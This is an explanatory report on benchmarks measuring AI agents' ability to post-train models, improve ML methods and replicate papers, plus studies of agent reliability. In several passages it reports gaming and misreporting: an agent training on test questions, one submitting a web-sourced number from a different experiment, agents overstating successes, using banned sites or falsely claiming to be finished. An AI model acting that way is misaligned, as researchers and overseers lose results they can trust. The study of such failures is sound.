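Post-training turns a language model that can only continue text into one that follows instructions and answers questions. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small model that has not had this training, and the agent has ten hours on a single powerful GPU to improve the model's score on one of seven tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, coding, medical advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correctly formatted commands for other software). The agent has internet access but gets no starter code or training data. It submits the trained model, and a program scores the model's answers. For creative writing and medical advice, that program is another language model.

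Each of four small models is paired with each of seven tests, which gives 28 tasks. The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests, with more weight on tests where the companies' own post-training gained less. A point on competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. The models score 7.5 before post-training, and the versions the companies released score 51.1.

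The table shows how much of that gap agents have closed. Rank and colleagues measured the scores up to and including Claude Opus 4.6's. The three below it come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a multi-agent system of the same name. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| System | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
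| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Companies' released versions | 51.1 | 100% |

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so progress has been very fast. The early gains were also the easiest, because an untrained model often knows an answer but gives it in the wrong format, which a few hours of simple training can fix. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples, without any training, raises their score from 7.5 to 18.1.

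About a third of Claude Opus 4.6's overall gain came from function calling, where the models it trained rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another quarter came from the science test, where they rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. The science questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would get 25%. On competition mathematics, the models reached only 5%, compared with 29% for the companies' versions.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily. They expected further gains to be much harder, because these would probably require reinforcement learning or training on the output of stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol has now passed 30. The models it trained score 94% on function calling, compared with 85% for the companies' versions, but still only 7.5% on competition mathematics.

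The newest agents may have closed the whole gap when training at least one model. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 50.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.8 when training only Qwen3-4B. The table above leaves out these scores because they come from a later version of the benchmark with different weights, and because Qwen3-4B may be easier to train than the other three models. In the same results, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.2 in a scaffold called Locus and 39.9 in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, so the scaffold still matters.

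Comparing an agent's model with a company's is also unfair in both directions. Companies spend thousands of GPU hours on post-training and the agent gets ten, but the agent only has to raise one number, while companies want a model that can chat, reason, write code and refuse dangerous requests in several languages. In one task an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's released version, but Google's version would still be the better choice as a general assistant.

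Another problem with the 89% is that the agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on function-calling test questions in other runs because it mistook them for training data. The benchmark gives a run the untrained model's score if a language model acting as a judge detects cheating, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed this check. How far to trust the score depends on how much cheating the judge misses.

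### MLS-Bench and FML-bench: improving on published methods

PostTrainBench mostly rewards an agent for applying known techniques well. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to measure whether agents can invent better ones. Each of its 140 tasks concerns one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model during training). The agent receives the code, the problem and full implementations of at least three strong published methods, and can edit only that component. In the main experiment, it has 20 actions, including three tests of its method, and then submits one of the versions it tested. It cannot search the web.

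The worst published method scores 0, the best scores 50, and the highest possible result scores 100. If the worst method is 60% accurate and the best is 80%, an agent's method that is 85% accurate scores 62.5. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the scores in those settings. A method that scores 60, 60 and 0 therefore gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40. This penalises a method that works only in the setting where the agent developed it.

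The best human methods average 42.6, which is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent at 36.0, up from 28.1 on its first test, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 34.9 and GPT-5.4 at 27.8. Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in two of the twelve research areas, robotics and optimisation, but fell far behind them in AI for science and trustworthy learning.

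The agents had been given these human methods, and submitting the best one unchanged would have scored about 43, so on average the agents' new ideas made the results worse. The task was hard, though. The instructions called for a new method, and each agent had three tests, whereas published methods are the ones that worked after many other ideas failed. Human researchers would probably also do badly with three tests.

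Giving the agents more resources had mixed results. Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro propose many more methods and run many more rounds of experiments on some of the tasks. Its best score rose on the simpler tasks but soon levelled off, and on a harder deep-learning task it never matched the human methods. They also gave agents control of a computing budget for five tasks on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. An agent could test small models before committing to bigger ones, as a human researcher would. Four of the five agents did worse with this control than without it.

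Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. When told to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones, the weaker agents improved, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about the same.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the more modest goal of improving an established method that has public code. Its 18 tasks cover subjects such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. An earlier *FML-bench* (2025) had eight tasks. The agent has 100 steps, each of which runs one modified version of the code and returns its score on validation data, which is set aside for checking progress. At the end, the software picks the version with the best validation score and tests it once on data the agent has never seen.

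A task's score is the improvement over the starting method, as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible results. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the score is 0.05, and any result below the starting point counts as zero. All six agents used GPT-5.4, so the differences come from how they decide what to try next. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a branching tree of ideas, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, a much simpler agent that keeps a change only if the score goes up, averaged 0.192.

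Those averages overstate the typical improvement. The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.94 on a task about removing the influence of some training data from a model, but its median score across the 18 tasks was only about 0.09, and on a task about training with a privacy guarantee it never beat the starting method. The benchmark's only human comparison is the published method. The agent had 100 attempts to improve the code, and nobody measured how far a competent researcher would get with the same number.

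### Where agents beat people

Some of the clearest wins for agents come from longer efforts to improve a single fixed measure. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model about the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to a set quality in as little time as possible. In a 2025 benchmark based on it, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved, even with hints. In 2026 Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over ways of training the model and reported that its agents beat its human baseline. The contestants publish their code, so an agent can start from years of other people's improvements. A change that speeds up training for a model this small may fail on a larger one. Lyu and colleagues make this point about machine-learning methods in general.

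In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave agents at Anthropic, which the company calls automated alignment researchers, the AI safety problem of improving weak-to-strong training. This method uses the imperfect answers of a weaker model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. Human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of work on existing methods. Several copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after another five days.

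This is an impressive result on a real research problem, though the comparison is not very even. The agents ran for about 800 hours in total, far longer than the human researchers worked, and could submit their methods to a server for scoring. Their best method reached 0.94 on new mathematics data but only 0.47 on coding, and it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training one of its production models.

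Anthropic has also given successive models the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up grew from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

A 52-fold speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Engineers at AI companies have already spent a lot of time optimising the code for their largest training runs, so it probably has much less room for improvement. Training is also only part of a research project. If it takes up 30% of a project's time, a 3-fold speed-up shortens the project by 20% and a 52-fold speed-up shortens it by 29%, so the growth from 3-fold to 52-fold has added less than the first 3-fold gain did.

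*Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested newer agents on larger parts of a language-model system. In pre-training, three leading agents beat a baseline from OLMo 2, an openly published language model. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a perplexity of 12.8 compared with the baseline's 14.2. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.) In post-training, the top agents matched but did not beat Miles, a system built by people. In a task to build an engine that serves a model to users, Opus 5.5's engine earned $11.52 per GPU-hour, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used engine written by people. But six of the agents' 11 engines scored zero. A company could discard those six and use the best one if it had a test that told them apart.

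### Why a trusted score helps so much

That kind of selection explains most of these successes. An agent can make progress even when most of its changes fail, as long as it can check each one against an accurate score that takes little compute. If only 3% of its ideas work, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one improvement in 100 tries.

The results from FML-bench fit this explanation well. Of the original six agents, the AI Scientist v2 had the highest average improvement but also failed most often, with about 27% of its steps crashing, timing out or breaking a rule of the task. AIDE failed least often, at 11%, and came third. The software discards broken versions of the code, and Zou and colleagues found no significant link between the share of steps that worked and the final score over all 324 runs.

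This works only if the score is quick to compute. Zou and colleagues chose tasks whose validation run takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU, and 100 steps still took more than a day. Large training runs can last for weeks, which makes 100 of them impractical, so researchers test ideas on small models and judge which ones will carry over. The agents in MLS-Bench did worse at this when they controlled the budget.

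The score also has to be accurate, and repeatedly picking the best result makes any error in it worse. Suppose an agent trains ten versions of a model that would each get 37% on a very long test, and measures each one on 150 questions. Luck will typically move each result by about four points, so the best of the ten will score around 43%, and the agent will report a six-point gain that doesn't exist. Lyu and colleagues saw a related problem when they let two automated search methods see only two of a task's three settings. Scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose while the score on the hidden one fell. FML-bench guards against this with a final test on unseen data. A research group could do the same, but only if the agent can't access that data.

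Finally, the task must be one where small changes can improve the score. Autoresearch came first among the six agents on the FML-bench tasks where small changes often helped, and last on the tasks where they rarely did. It rejects any change that doesn't help immediately, so it can't reach an idea that takes several steps to improve the score.

### What the scores leave out

In all of these benchmarks, a person has already chosen the question. The organisers of the Kaggle contests in MLE-bench offered almost $2 million in prizes between them, so someone thought the answers were worth paying for. They had also collected and cleaned the data and chosen a measure of success. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may begin without a clear problem, and that working out which data and measure to use is part of the job. Even the MLS-Bench tasks, which call for new methods,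 come with a research question, strong methods to beat and a marked section of code to change.

An agent's score also doesn't show whether the agent would notice that the measure was wrong. In the invented project from earlier, a research group removes duplicate documents from its training data. Suppose the group's test set accidentally contains some of the same documents. A model trained on the duplicates will have memorised parts of the test, so removing them will make the score worse. An agent that keeps only the changes that raise the score will put the duplicates back. Its logged scores will rise steadily, and it will have followed its instructions. A careful researcher might wonder why cleaner data made the model worse and look for the overlap, but would get no credit in a benchmark for finding it.

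The scores partly reflect whether an agent knows when to give up on an approach, because an agent that wastes time has less left for better ideas. Rank and colleagues found that every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The agents often rewrote the same training script, sometimes up to ten times, without trying a different kind of training. *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code changed strategy only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the TrainExplorer system, which first picks out several possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. Using the same model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and Claude Code scored 31.7. Part of this gain comes from TrainExplorer changing only one component at a time so that it can see what each change does.

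Zou and colleagues also built a seventh agent that follows a simple rule. It starts like Autoresearch and switches to exploring several branches when the score has stopped improving for a set number of steps. It averaged 0.208, the highest of the seven. The rule works because the score shows when the agent is stuck. The benchmark grades only the best version, so an agent that found its best version at step 10 and wasted the next 90 steps gets the same score as one that stopped at step 10.

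Much research offers no such signal. If a group tests a new idea and sees no effect, the idea may be wrong, the experiment may have been too small to show the effect, or the code may have a bug. Each explanation calls for a different next step, so the group has to work out which is right before deciding whether to continue.

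## Replicating published papers

Researchers use "replicating a paper" for two tasks of very different difficulty. In the easier one, the agent has the original code and data and has to reproduce the published result by rerunning the code on the data. In the harder one, it has only the text of the paper and has to write the code itself.

People often fail to reproduce machine-learning papers, with or without the original code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers fully reproduced 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long effort to rebuild papers without the original code, which succeeded with 162 of 255. Both rates are about 64%, so an agent that fails a third of the time may be no worse than a competent person. Some of its failures would come from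 faults in the papers.

### Running the authors' own code

CORE-Bench tests the easier task. Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code, data and software settings in one runnable package. They wrote questions about each paper's results, such as what test accuracy a neural network reached after ten passes through the data.

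Every paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for setting up the right software, and has to run the code. At the Hard level, it gets the code, the data and a README file, so it must install the software and work out which command produces the result.

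An agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly. Some results change slightly from run to run, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range where they expected another run to fall. The best score in 2024 was 21% on the Hard tasks and 60% on the Easy tasks, where the agent already had the results in its files.

A year later the benchmark was nearly solved. On 3 December 2025, Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got far better results than Kapoor's group had with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The group spent three days checking the result before accepting it.

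Correcting the grading also made a large difference. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 78% with automatic grading, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, and Aigazine reports that its score rose to 95% after people graded the answers by hand. On a 45-task test, the difference is about eight tasks that the agent got right but the program marked wrong. Weaker models had rarely got far enough to expose these errors.

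Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then read the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the Hard tasks. They also found 20 tasks with a shortcut, usually a file that already contained the answer, so an agent could read it without running anything. They removed or repaired these tasks and added ten new ones. The best agents still scored between 97% and 100% on the corrected set of 39 tasks, so neither the errors nor the shortcuts explain the high scores.

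The scaffold still mattered a great deal, as the results on the corrected set show:

| Model | Its developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 85% | 51% |

The models' reasoning settings differ somewhat between columns, and one task is worth about 2.6 points, so the small gaps mean little. But CORE-Agent had the best result in the table with one model and the worst with another. Someone who tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it fails half of these tasks.

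Logs from one task show how GPT-5.4 could do so much worse in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. The task was to reproduce a classifier's accuracy. In Codex CLI, the data-loading program crashed because the name of the working folder was too long for the operating system. The agent identified the cause, changed one setting and ran the authors' code to the end. In CORE-Agent, the model found its data folder empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

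Across all the logs, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. Some of this gap must exist because agents rewrite code when the problem is hard. But on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, the success rates were still 96% and 68%.

CORE-Bench includes only papers that Siegel and colleagues had already reproduced, with code that runs in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a clear selection bias. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial with 20 machine-learning and social-science papers that nobody had screened in this way. Five of the researchers acted as evaluators and tried to reproduce one result from each paper, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4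 in Codex CLI.

Working alone took 2.1 times as long as working with the agent, and in five of the 25 solo sessions the evaluator reached the three-hour limit without finishing. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent (76%), the evaluators reported that it did everything itself once they had started it. The same model and scaffold reached 95% or more on the benchmark. The agent had instructions to ask for help after two or three failed attempts, which would lower the rate, and with 25 sessions the true figure could easily be 60% or 85%. There was no answer key, so the 19 sessions show that the agent finished but not that its answers were right.

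### Rebuilding a paper from its text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the harder task of rebuilding a paper's experiments from scratch, using 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It submits its own code with one script that runs everything. The test software copies the submission to a clean machine and runs the script there, which separates results the code produces from numbers the agent saved earlier.

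Nearly every agent would get zero if the only grades were "replicated" and "not replicated", so Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break it into a tree of requirements, called a rubric. The root is a requirement such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Below it are the separate contributions, then the experiments behind each one, and so on down to requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, or leaves, in total. The agent never sees the rubric.

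Each leaf passes or fails. The score of every item above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, with weights that reflect importance rather than difficulty. The score at the root is the replication score. The three types of leaf are Code Development, which checks whether the code looks correct; Execution, which checks whether it ran; and Result Match, which checks whether the output agrees with the paper.

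One of the papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after people correct it on others. Its authors found that a component they call the frequency prior improves their forecasts. One Result Match leaf requires the agent's own results to show that removing the frequency prior lowers the average F1 score in every setup tested. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things, the share of a method's positive answers that are right and the share of true cases it finds.)

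To pass this leaf, the agent has to write both versions of the method and train and test them in every setup. After the clean run, the judge, a language model, receives the paper, the rubric, this one requirement and up to ten of the submission's most relevant files. For a Result Match leaf, these are the documentation, the main script, its log and any files the run produced. If the log shows F1 falling in only eight of nine setups, the leaf scores 0 because the requirement covers every setup.

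Suppose the branch for this experiment has three leaves, with weights of 1 for the code, 1 for running it and 2 for the result. The agent passes the first two and fails the third, so the branch scores 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the branch carries a tenth of the paper's total weight, it adds 5 percentage points to the replication score.

A person would need tens of hours to grade one submission like this. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, does it for about $66. To check its accuracy, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge agreed with the human graders on 83% of leaves and had an F1 of 0.83.

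With some 400 leaf requirements per paper, random grading errors largely cancel out, but systematic errors would not. If the judge wrongly passed 17% of the unmet requirements and wrongly failed 17% of the met ones, a submission that deserved 20% would score about 30%. The judge can't be passing missing work at that rate, because some weak agents scored under 5%. Its mistakes are probably concentrated on submissions that look plausible and partly work, which are the ones a research group would most want graded correctly.

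### Scores on PaperBench since 2025

The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%. They note that the new prompts may have suited OpenAI's models better.

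The agents' final scripts could run for up to 12 hours on the clean machine, but the average script took 5.5 minutes. Some of these papers involve training many models, so the agents must have left out most of the experiments, shrunk them or written code that crashed.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD. Three people attempted each of four papers, and the most successful of the three continued after the first week. On the three papers with complete data, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. As in RE-Bench, the agent was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The participants could use AI assistants, so the 41.4% isn't purely human work. It is also a demanding baseline, because it comes from the best of three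 attempts by people who chose papers they felt confident about.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored higher than any of its earlier models, but on a subset of ten papers with smaller data files and no web browsing. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that score is for the full test, it is about three times the best result of early 2025.

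However, PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which grades only the Code Development leaves and never runs the code. LLM Stats does not list which version Kimi K2.5 was tested on. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, nearly double its full score. Starace and colleagues found that o1's full score on a paper was roughly 0.45 times its Code-Dev score plus 5 points. If the 63.5% came from Code-Dev and the same relation held, the full score would be about 34%. This is only a rough estimate, since the relation is weak even for o1, but it shows how much a score depends on which version the developer ran.

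### What half the requirements are worth

The gap between the two versions also shows that an agent can earn many points by writing code that looks right, even for experiments it never completes.

In the invented project on duplicate documents, suppose a group publishes the finding that removing duplicates improves a small language model, and an agent tries to replicate it. The agent writes the program that removes duplicates, builds both datasets, and trains and tests a model on the cleaned one, but stops before doing the same with the other. It might have met four-fifths of the requirements, but it has replicated none of the finding because it has no second model to compare with the first.

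Conversely, an agent might reproduce the main comparison perfectly but score only 50% because it skipped a dozen minor experiments in the appendix. A researcher who wanted to know whether the method works would still be satisfied. Giving important results more weight is meant to reduce this problem, but in a weighted average, enough minor results can still make up for a missing central one.

A score of 21% doesn't mean that an agent replicated a fifth of the papers or a fifth of each paper's findings. The score is a reasonable way to track progress across models, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's replication would need to know which Result Match leaves passed and whether the paper's main claim depends on the ones that failed.

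### RECLAIM: one result per paper

Salunkhe and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by fixing a single target for each paper. Their benchmark, RECLAIM, contains 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the central claim, and specified the published result and how close the agent has to get to it. For example, one paper presents a way to adapt image-recognition models, and the agent has to reach the reported 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent earns zero if it copies the number instead of running the experiment.

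PaperBench hides the authors' code even when it exists. RECLAIM gives the agent whatever the authors released, so it covers both kinds of replication and an intermediate one in which the agent has the code but must train the model itself. Salunkhe and colleagues checked how common each situation was among 687 papers from the conference. About 10% fit none of these situations because they had no experiments to reproduce or relied on material that outsiders can't get.

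| What the authors released | Share of papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| Data but no code | 13% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two rows, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results by how common each situation is gives a success rate of about 30%. The true rate may be lower, because Salunkhe and colleagues favoured papers that need less computing.

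The 41% is far below the scores above 90% on CORE-Bench, although in both cases the agent has everything it needs. The RECLAIM papers are newer, and their experiments often need GPUs. The experiments also had to run on a different kind of computer cluster from the original, and some software packages didn't exist for the new one. The agents were also weaker. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, all in a simple scaffold, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Leading models would probably do considerably better. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% on ReproBAIT, a test of reproducing biological AI models from published papers. RECLAIM and ReproBAIT differ in their models, papers and grading, so the difference in models alone can't explain the gap.

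RECLAIM's grader also scores each attempt from 0 to 10, which shows how often agents got close. Given code and data but no trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers and the full result on nine. Across the four agents, the number of papers with at least a partial result ranged from 9 to 23, while the full success rate ranged only from 15% to 27%. Stronger agents made more progress but were not much more likely to replicate a paper fully.

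In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the accepted range. Nobody has reproduced these papers by hand on the same cluster, so the cause could be a subtle mistake by the agent, ordinary variation between training runs or an error in the paper. Counting all 76 as successes would raise the overall success rate from 18% to 37%, which is still low.

The agents did not fail for lack of computing power. Failed attempts used on average 29% of the available GPU time. On the 12 papers with the largest GPU allowance, the agents used 6% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

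### Checking against a known answer

Replication is a good test of whether an agent can follow a long specification. Rebuilding a PaperBench paper takes an expert at least several days, and one wrong setting early on can ruin all the work that follows. The most common mistake in RECLAIM was not checking for such errors. In 63 of 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents usually ran the authors' scripts. When they had to rebuild something, they tested it against a figure in the paper before spending GPU time on it.

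The agents also often misjudged whether they had succeeded, even though they could compare their results with published numbers. They reported 128 successes, while the grader, another language model that examines the logs and output files, counted 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 but had 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported too few, 19 when it had 27. The grader makes mistakes too, although its verdicts agreed with human graders about as well as those of PaperBench's judge did.

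An agent that gets 60% accuracy when replicating a paper that reported 79% can tell that something is wrong. Original research has no published result to compare against, so success at replication is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a new experiment of the same length.

An agent that knows the published result can also keep adjusting settings until its number matches, then stop without having reproduced the method. Contamination is more likely than in a shadow evaluation, because the paper and often its code are public. In 10 of 646 PaperBench runs, the agent used websites that the rules banned, such as the original paper's code repository, and Starace and colleagues set those scores to zero.

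None of these benchmarks gives an agent credit for showing that a paper is wrong, which is one of the main reasons to replicate papers. An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is strong evidence that the paper is wrong only if the agent can reproduce nearly all sound papers. Suppose 80% of the papers in a field are sound, and an agent reproduces 40% of the sound ones and none of the others. When it fails on a paper, the chance that the paper is sound drops only from 80% to about 70%. If the agent could reproduce 95% of the sound papers, a failure would cut that chance to about 17%.

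## How much results vary when an agent repeats a task

An agent that fails once might succeed on the next attempt, so running it again can help. How much it helps depends on whether one good run is enough or every run has to be good.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt and makes k independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

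1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all of them succeed is

p^k

An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts) and a 6% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^k).

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, and Rabanser and colleagues report that agent benchmarks mostly measure success on a single run, so most benchmark scores estimate p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. A few results count the best of several attempts. For example, o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench doubled when it had eight tries. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons come from repeated runs, but they also describe the average chance of success.

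Both formulas assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every task, like the erratic agent in the earlier example. For the steady agent, which always solved the same tasks, pass@k and pass^k are equal. The gap between them shows how much of an agent's failure is due to chance, and measuring it requires running each task several times.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In the 26 checked tasks from τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The researchers used 12 metrics to measure the four dimensions of reliability described earlier.

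| Dimension | What the researchers did | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the outcomes agree, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, how much time and money vary |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats, reworded the instructions in five ways | Success in each condition as a share of normal success |
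| Predictability | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | Had a language model read the logs for broken rules | How often the agent breaks a rule, how severe the harm is |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety has its own score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

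Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. A task with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. An error in the preprint's formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so the preprint's consistency figures were too low. The figures below use the corrected formula.

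### What a consistency score means

According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.60. Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering a question correctly and p(1 − p) is the chance that one run succeeds and the next fails. A score of 0.60 puts that second chance at 0.10 on average, or about 0.125 after correcting for having only five runs. Dividing 0.125 by the 62.8% success rate shows that about a fifth of GPT-5.5's successes would turn into failures on a second attempt.

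The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA answered 68.5% of the questions correctly and had a consistency of 0.84. By the same calculation, it would repeat about 93% of its successes. The least accurate agent, which answered 12.9% correctly, also had a consistency of 0.84, but only because it nearly always failed. It would repeat about 61% of its successes. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

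Consistency also depends on the type of task. On τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. This means it would repeat about 93% of its successes there, compared with 80% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier.

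### Has reliability risen as fast as success?

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

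Part of that contrast comes from how the score works. A weak agent that always fails gets full marks for outcome consistency, and most models already score close to 1 when tools break or data formats change, which leaves newer models little room to improve. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy scores 0.82 for reliability and one with 79.2% scores 0.84, though almost anyone would choose the second. The individual metrics are more useful than the overall score. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, whereas consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures improved little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

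In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may still be improving fast, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their linear trend continued, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

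None of these tasks is machine-learning research, so the exact percentages don't apply to it. The most common safety failure, charging or refunding a customer the wrong amount, has no close equivalent in a training run. Sensitivity to wording probably applies to research too. The most reliable agent on GAIA kept only 77% of its normal success rate when the researchers reworded the questions, which would lower its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little from rewording. Rabanser and colleagues think a reworded question can start an agent on a different search, and the differences build up over later steps. A research project offers more possible first steps than a GAIA question, and two people will rarely describe it in the same words.

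### Whether agents can tell when they have failed

An inconsistent agent would be much easier to use if it flagged its own failures. Calibration and discrimination measure different aspects of how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on 80% of the tasks it rates as 80% likely to succeed. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

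An agent could be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, or the reverse. If it succeeds on 70 of 100 jobs and reports 70% confidence in every one, its calibration is perfect, but a researcher can't tell which 30 to check. If it instead reports 95% for its successes and 90% for its failures, it is badly overconfident, but she could find every failure by checking the jobs with the lowest ratings.

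Newer models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, has not improved noticeably on GAIA, and some of the most recent models are worse at it than older ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 for discrimination, but the most accurate agent on GAIA scored only 0.57. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence ratings didn't help in choosing which answers to trust. Only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped, and only modestly.

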